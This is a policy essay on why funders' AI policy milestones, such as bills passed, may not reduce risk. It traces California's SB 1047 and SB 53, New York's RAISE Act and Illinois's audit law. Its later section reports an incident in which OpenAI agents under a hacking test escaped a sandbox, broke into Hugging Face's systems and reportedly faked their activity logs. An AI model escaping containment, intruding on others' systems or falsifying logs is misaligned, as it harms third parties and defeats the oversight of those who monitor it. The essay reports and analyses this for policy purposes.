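# When AI policy is enacted but risk does not fall: the problem with policy milestones

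## Why funders count policy milestones, and the steps between a law and lower risk

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, including those meant to prevent catastrophes. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the dangers that most worry their organisation: people using AI to design biological weapons or entrench authoritarian rule, advanced AI agents escaping human control, and military and information systems changing too fast for governments to handle. Philanthropic funders pay researchers and advocates to get governments to act on such dangers. To tell whether the money is working, they often look to policy milestones. A policy milestone is an observable policy event that a funder or advocate counts as progress toward lower risk, such as a legislature passing a bill,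 a government creating an agency, or heads of state signing a declaration.

Funding for this work is growing fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of rough estimates, puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. Only part of this money goes to policy work.

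### Why nobody sees the final result

A charity that vaccinates children against measles can count measles cases the following year. A funder of AI policy has no such count, because the catastrophe it is trying to prevent will in most cases not happen, at least for a good while, even if the work is useless.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a law works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without a certain law and 0.5% with a version of the law that works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the law does nothing and about 95% if it works. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the law works should be about 51% confident after ten such years. If a catastrophe does happen, the funder learns from it too late to use the information.

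So funders must judge by earlier events, and not only in AI. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) opens with a case from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union. They briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill the same year, and the resulting programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states decommission their weapons. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Nobody knows how many nuclear attacks this prevented, and it may have prevented none. But terrorists cannot steal a dismantled warhead, so the number dismantled is closely tied to the risk of an attack. AI policy has no agreed equivalent of this measure.

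### Output, outcome and impact

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which someone expects an activity to achieve its final goal. Evaluators divide the activity's results into output, outcome and impact. A road outside a school can illustrate the difference.

Suppose a town council wants fewer children to be injured on a road by a school, so it lowers the speed limit and puts up signs. The new limit and signs are the output, which is what the programme produces. If drivers slow down, that change in behaviour is the outcome. The impact is the final effect, fewer injured children. Drivers may ignore the signs, or they may slow down at the school and then speed up on the next street, where other children cross. The council can count its signs in an afternoon and check speeds with a radar gun within a week, but it may need a decade of injury figures to tell whether fewer children are being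 hurt, because one road has few accidents.

In AI policy, the law is the output, a change in what AI developers do is the outcome, and lower risk is the impact. From the public's perspective, the law is still an output, because enacting it does not by itself make anyone safer. Someone assessing a single advocacy grant might instead call the law an outcome, since the grantee produced only briefings and draft text.

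### Eight steps from a bill to lower risk

The theory of change for a law meant to make AI developers more careful has roughly eight steps. Each step leaves different evidence, visible to different people.

| Step | What one can observe | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The legislature passes the bill | Votes and the final text | Anyone, the same day |
| 2. The governor or president signs it (enactment) | A signature or a veto | Anyone |
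| 3. The application date arrives, and the duties bind | The date in the text, and any later law that moves it | Anyone who keeps track of amendments |
| 4. The government staffs and funds the authority in charge | Budget lines, vacancies, guidance, a working channel for reports | Legislators, auditors, journalists |
| 5. The authority enforces the duties | Lawsuits and fines; inspections and demands for information often stay confidential | The authority and the company; the public sees a part |
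| 6. Developers comply with the text | Published safety documents, filed reports | The public for some of it; regulators, auditors and employees for the rest |
| 7. Developers change their conduct | Later releases, more testing or tighter security than the company would have chosen anyway | Mostly company insiders, and outside evaluators with access |
| 8. Risk falls | Nothing direct; only incidents, near misses and expert estimates | Nobody |

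There is less evidence about the steps lower in the table, and less of it is public. Anyone can look up the date of a vote, but whether a statute made a company test a model for longer depends on what the company would otherwise have done, and even its own managers may disagree about that.

Completing one step also does not guarantee the next. After a legislature passes a bill, the governor can veto it or agree to sign only if the legislature rewrites it. An enacted law may not apply to anyone for years, because companies and officials need time to prepare, and opponents can use that time to get its duties postponed or reduced.

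The next step is implementation, the work that makes a law usable. Legislatures often assign duties and funding separately. In the United States, for example, Congress can create an office in one bill and leave its budget to another. An authority may also have no engineers on its staff, in which case developers will send their safety reports to people who cannot judge them. Even a capable authority's record is ambiguous. If it has fined nobody, every company may be obeying the law, or no one may be checking.

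A company can comply with a law without lowering the risk, because the law may require too little. For example, if a law requires developers to publish how they limit catastrophic risk, a developer can comply fully by publishing the procedure it has followed for two years, without changing anything in its laboratories. Publication may still be useful because outsiders can then hold the company to its procedure, but that is a further step, which can also fail. A law can also miss its target if its thresholds exclude the model that matters or its definitions leave out the kind of incident that occurs.

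At the last step, developers may change their conduct without making the world safer. Muehlhauser asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or raise it by giving an advantage to developers in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He calls this "sign uncertainty": the funder does not know whether reaching the goal would help or hurt. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If 20 of those 60 percentage points shift from achieving nothing to doing 100 units of harm, the chance of success is still 40%, but the expected value drops to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000.

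The eight steps are a simplification, and real events sometimes skip steps or happen out of order. Companies may change their conduct before the application date to avoid a rush later, and a bill that fails can still frighten an industry into voluntary measures. An international pledge is not enacted and usually has no authority to enforce it, so it must influence developers in some other way. But anyone who claims that a law has reduced risk is in effect claiming that, for each step, either something happened or the law worked without it.

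### How funders judge policy grants

Coefficient Giving has published its criteria for one large pool of governance money. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on policy development, law, international governance, company policy and related subjects. It named six considerations:

- theory of change: a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe
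- track record
- strategic judgment
- awareness of what could go wrong with the project
- cost-effectiveness
- scale, with first grants typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years

Applicants first filled in a form that should take about an hour, which staff judged mainly on the first three considerations. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and a grant investigation could follow. Staff weighed everything "holistically", and most people rejected at the first stage received no feedback. None of the six considerations mentions a law or what happens after one passes. The question about theory of change concerns only the final effect, which nobody will observe, so staff have to judge whether the argument is plausible.

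A smaller fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, takes a similar approach. According to *Our grantmaking process*, it asks for a clear theory of change and looks at track record, but it will also fund projects whose case for impact is "more vague" if its grantmakers think they are good enough.

Funders have been slow to commit to a list of particular policies. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because its expectations about their effects were still changing. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen could name proposals they found valuable, including SB 53, a California bill on the safety practices of large AI developers. They said they test different theories of change and adapt, and are usually sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. Coefficient Giving has also claimed that ten years of its grants show that philanthropy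 can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks" from AI. Its supporting examples concern visibility into AI systems, safeguards and the capacity of the field. People can observe these, but can only infer that they lower risk.

The funder does check some of its forecasts against what happens. Prieto (2022) explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff who recommend a grant can attach forecasts to it, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a given milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all the causes they fund, and had marked 743 of them true or false. One forecast was that a grantee would help to secure more than 20 new cage-free pledges, improving the lives of more than 20 million hens "if implemented". The pledges are the output, and the improvement in the hens' lives is the impact, which depends on the pledges being carried out.

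Events that staff called 60% likely happened roughly that often, and the same held for most other levels of confidence. But the forecasts did a poor job of separating what would happen from what would not. Prieto measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and the organisation scored 0.217. He adds that the person who made a forecast usually also judged whether it had come true, and that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead, so most had a short horizon for judging a law's effects.

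Advocates whom these funders have turned down want something stricter. They complain that the major AI safety funders use no formal written criteria. Without scores, weights or a benchmark, they argue, applicants cannot tell what a good result would have looked like, and the funder cannot tell whether it is following its own priorities or its staff's tastes. They propose the scoring rubric that many public agencies and ordinary foundations use, which awards points for specified results and requires a written reason whenever a grantmaker overrules the total.

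Coefficient Giving did publish criteria for its open call, so the complaint is too strong if taken literally. But it did not publish how much each criterion counts or what would satisfy it, which applicants need to know. Grantmakers have replied that good cost-effectiveness estimates are so hard in this field that qualitative judgement is the best anyone can do. They also worry about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it. If a funder scores advocates on meetings with congressional staff, advocates will book many useless meetings. The critics answer that funders can also score the quality of the meetings.

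Coefficient Giving also tries to make grants quickly. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that he wanted to grow without "becoming too bureaucratic to pivot", and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its investigator. The funder approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. That haste is defensible if powerful AI may be a few years off. But it relies more on the judgement of individual staff, and Prieto's figures, which are old and were produced in a hurry, give only modest support for trusting that judgement.

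A rubric would not remove the difficulty either, because somebody would still have to decide which of the eight steps earns the points. A first grant of one or two years may well end before the law it helped to pass binds anyone.

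## Bills passed and then vetoed or rewritten: California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

On 28 and 29 August 2024, California's Assembly and Senate passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to keep the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties. The votes were 48–16 and 30–9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but that requires 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won.

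### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the size of a training run, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that a company built by giving a covered model a large amount of further training. The bill was aimed at "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, or comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight. Developers of covered models would have had to do the following:

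- Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write and publish a safety protocol.
- Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
- Hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
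- Hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026, and publish the auditor's report with redactions.
- Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Most of these provisions concerned what a developer does in its laboratories, out of public view. The ban on releasing a dangerous model went furthest, because it could have stopped a launch. But the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model was dangerous, and the state would have learned of a bad judgement through an auditor or an employee, or after an accident.

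The bill also let the attorney general sue developers if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and a court order. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of companies that had similar models, so a developer with weaker precautions than its rivals would have had trouble defending them.

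SB 1047 also protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the size thresholds. It provided for a public computing cluster, but only if a later budget funded it.

### Why the governor refused to sign

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local (2026). OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, and some Silicon Valley figures dismissed the danger as science fiction. Business groups were against it as well. After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's lead in the industry.

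Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill put strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the argument that California had no role in the matter.

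A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on the transparency of large developers, despite his earlier objection to size thresholds. Like SB 1047, it starts at 10²⁶ training operations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes, and it puts its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 is therefore no better than SB 1047 at catching small, specialised models. The strictness of SB 1047's duties probably troubled Newsom more than whom they covered.

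### The experts' report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and finished on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto.

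Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any bill and set out eight principles. They favour more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. They also address two of the questions in Newsom's message. They argue that policymakers' evidence should include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They describe thresholds, such as those based on the amount of computing, as imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to keep a way of changing them. The principles do not mention liability, a shutdown capability or a ban on releasing dangerous models, which were SB 1047's strongest provisions.

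Within about a month, Wiener added new transparency duties and whistleblower protections to SB 53, a bill he had already introduced. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 without SB 1047's audits or shutdown rule. The timing suggests the report helped, but Wiener also knew by then what Newsom would not sign.

### New York passes one text and enacts another

In June 2025, without waiting for the Californian experts, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores. The passed text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), closely resembles SB 1047. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, the same ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and a nearly identical list of four kinds of safety incident. Unlike SB 1047, it has no audits, shutdown rule or suits for damages.

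Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York governors can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. In her memorandum, Hochul complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the second bill in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

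The second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is more than an amendment, because it repeals the whole article that the legislature had passed and replaces it. Until then, New York had a law that neither Governor Hochul nor the legislative leaders meant to apply. Under its own terms, that law would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, on about 19 March, eight days before she signed its replacement.

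| | Text passed in June 2025 | Text after the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment where there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; a duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it |
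| Harm the act is aimed at | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Authority | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
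| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The new revenue test exempts some developers from the main duties. The passed text would have applied those duties to a start-up that had spent $150 million training a frontier model but earned little. The final text requires such a company only to publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even these lighter duties are hard to enforce, because the attorney general can seek penalties only from the large developers.

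The definition of an incident shrank more than the table shows. The passed text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it) if the theft clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the final text, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, which is too late for a report to prevent the first harm. The new definition does provide early warning in one case, because a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

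The passed text would have allowed a first fine of 2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The maximum for that company is now 0.2%. The passed text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation, but the new section on violations omits that power.

But the rewriting also added things the legislature had left out in June. The passed text sent reports to the attorney general and the emergency services division but provided no staff or money to read them. The new office can write regulations and must set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers pay its running costs, so it does not depend wholly on the state budget. They must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

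Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find the remaining differences between the two states minor but meaningful, and think their convergence matters more. A single set of rules is cheaper for companies to follow. It may also be harder for the federal government to challenge, which mattered to New York. Eight days before Hochul signed the original bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws, so the RAISE Act could lose some of its force before it takes effect.

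### Illinois brings back the audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, despite the Trump administration's opposition. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind and the first to make large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The rest of the act closely follows the California and New York laws, including the $500 million revenue threshold and New York's penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

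The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the start of its audit requirement at 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signature. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins in this later phase, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). If these dates hold, the audit requirement, the law's most original provision, will produce few results until some time in 2028.

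Passing an audit in Illinois will also mean less than passing one in California would have. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer had met its duties, including taking reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Illinois mainly requires a developer to disclose its own plans for limiting catastrophic risk, so a company could pass by faithfully carrying out a modest plan.

### What a funder would have got wrong

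A funder who recorded SB 1047 as a success on 29 August 2024 would have been wrong 31 days later, when the governor vetoed it, as far as the law itself is concerned. No developer had to comply with the bill, and the state never set up the board it called for.

The mistake about the RAISE Act is smaller, and its size depends on how the funder expected the act to reduce risk. If the funder expected it to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, nearly all of the value was lost when the ban was removed. If the funder expected it to give the public and the state more information, much of the value remained, though fewer incidents are reportable. The maximum fines fell by 90%, and the start date moved back more than nine months, from March 2026 to January 2027. However, the funder would have underestimated how well equipped the state would be to carry out the law.

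Counting a bill only once it was signed would have prevented the mistake about SB 1047, which was vetoed, but not the one about the RAISE Act, because Hochul signed the old text as well as the rewritten one. Forecasts like those Coefficient Giving's staff attach to grants would not have prevented the second mistake either, unless they were carefully worded. The forecast "New York will enact a safety law for frontier developers by the end of 2025" came true, but it would have come true with almost any text under the RAISE Act's name.

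### Did the veto cost two years, or did the bill still change policy?

On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, lamented in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" for responsible rules. But in a joint statement the same day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Newsom similarly wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

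Later events are better evidence of the bill's influence than these remarks. The veto led directly to the experts' report, and Wiener's next bill became law. New York's legislators reused whole definitions from SB 1047, and Illinois has enacted the bill's idea of annual audits, although nothing shows that Illinois took it from California. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the 2025 state bills' focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. This influence can also count against the bill, because legislators learned from the fight to leave out liability, which SB 1047's supporters had considered important enough to fight for. Nobody can say whether California would have passed a transparency law in 2025 if Wiener had never tried the stronger one.

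A former OpenAI employee, whom Mission Local does not name, said that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. That estimate is about right for audits, too high for transparency, and too low for the ban on dangerous releases and the suits for damages. Most of SB 1047's duties would have applied from January 2025, the usual date for a California law signed the previous autumn. The duty to publish a safety protocol instead came about a year later, in January 2026, with SB 53. Audits would have begun in January 2026 and will now begin in January 2028, in Illinois. None of the three states now has the release ban or the suits for damages in its law. New York enacted the ban in December 2025, but amendments repealed it three months later.

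These figures hold only if SB 1047 would have survived as written. New York's example makes that doubtful, and companies might have sued or asked the legislature for more time. Still, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill under its former name, Encode Justice, argues that California could have started working out how to run mandatory audits. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both men have an interest in showing that the bill would have helped.

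Some people think the veto lost little. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On that view, SB 53 was an improvement. Newsom's office answered critics in 2026 by pointing to SB 53, which it described as a law the state can update as threats change. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, where Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

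## A law in force that did not apply: California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 got further than SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers in July 2026. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

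### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, with fine-tuning and other later training counted. The $500 million revenue test that makes it a large frontier developer includes the revenue of its affiliates. Large frontier developers must do the following:

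- Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
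- Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the company's risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Send the governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
- Report each critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
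- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers the same lighter duties as New York's final text and likewise sets no fine for them. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

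The act does not set an acceptable level of risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a July 2025 draft called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for the companies' safety plans. The biggest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the act, but a large company that breaks its own published framework now breaks state law. This gives companies a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely.

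California's public records law does not cover the incident reports, summaries of internal risk or employees' reports that the state receives. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. So during the law's first year, outsiders had no official figure for how many incidents companies had reported.

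SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

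However, these rules cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but not necessarily for reporting a dangerous but legal practice. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

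### A complaint in the sixth week

In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation, reported in *Fortune* (Nolan, 2026), also concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI disputes the allegation and says that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework.

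Because companies write their own frameworks, a dispute like this is hard for an outsider to win. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to prefer someone else's reading of a document that OpenAI wrote. A company can also present a change to its framework as a clarification. OpenAI had 30 days to publish and justify a modified framework if its statement changed what the framework required, but it owed the public nothing more if the statement only explained the existing text. Anyone can compare the two documents, but only people inside OpenAI know which reading its staff followed before the complaint.

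Still, the Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had broken the law, whereas a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

### The breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Over about two and a half days, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

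### Why the state did not count it as an incident

On 10 August, a committee of California's Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. That threshold is the act's four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the breach compares |
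|---|---|
| Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported death or injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The right kind of event, but far too little reported harm |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no reported death or injury |
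| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the company has in place, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", if this happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves a single incident of a listed kind that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, the same scale of harm as in New York's final text. Two of the listed kinds fit the breach well: a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. But Hugging Face said the agents had opened only five datasets belonging to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

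The requirement of death or injury suits a chemical leak better than a cyberattack. Agents could break into one company after another without hurting anyone, and none of the break-ins would be reportable under the first three rows of the table until a single incident caused more than $1 billion in damage. The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of model weights that damages property. The legislature did not explain in the act why AI developers need not report such a theft to the state.

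As in New York, only the part about deception can apply before anyone suffers harm, and here the state's conclusion is less secure. The law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an independent report by the research nonprofit METR that Mission Local describes. If they did so to mislead OpenAI, the exclusion may not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit that deception.

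People could still dispute whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were mostly after the answers to their test, and they did little lasting damage. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A careful official could have decided either way. Snow also testified before METR published its findings about the logs in late August. In a later statement to Mission Local, his office said only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

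The workload concern is fair, since a small office cannot investigate every stolen password. But even under a wider definition, the 15 days would start only when the developer discovers the incident. Hugging Face shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and a developer that does not notice its agents escaping has nothing to report. Any report would also have gone to the state in confidence. KQED points out that no law requires AI developers to disclose such escapes to the public, the way California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

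At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders cannot see the summaries of internal risk. The act also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or demand its records. If a company has reported nothing, the office may be unable to tell whether it had no incidents, missed them or kept quiet.

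OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger. They may be sincere, but the change would also suit the company, because a reporting law does less harm to a company that already publishes embarrassing incidents than to rivals that have published none. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes as of July. Meta has since disclosed some too.

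### The state sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena alongside wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey California's laws. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

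The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws in its caption: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers harms to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53.

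SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include violations of other statutes. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* does not mention SB 53 when describing the claims. It reports that the unfair competition claim concerns misleading statements about safety and agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems, and that the nuisance claim is that unsafe training and testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to potential harm that outweighs the value of the work.

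Some of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and told customers and the public that its safeguards were stronger than they were. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their published frameworks or misleading people about whether they are following them. The internal policies may not be part of OpenAI's framework, which could be one reason to use other laws.

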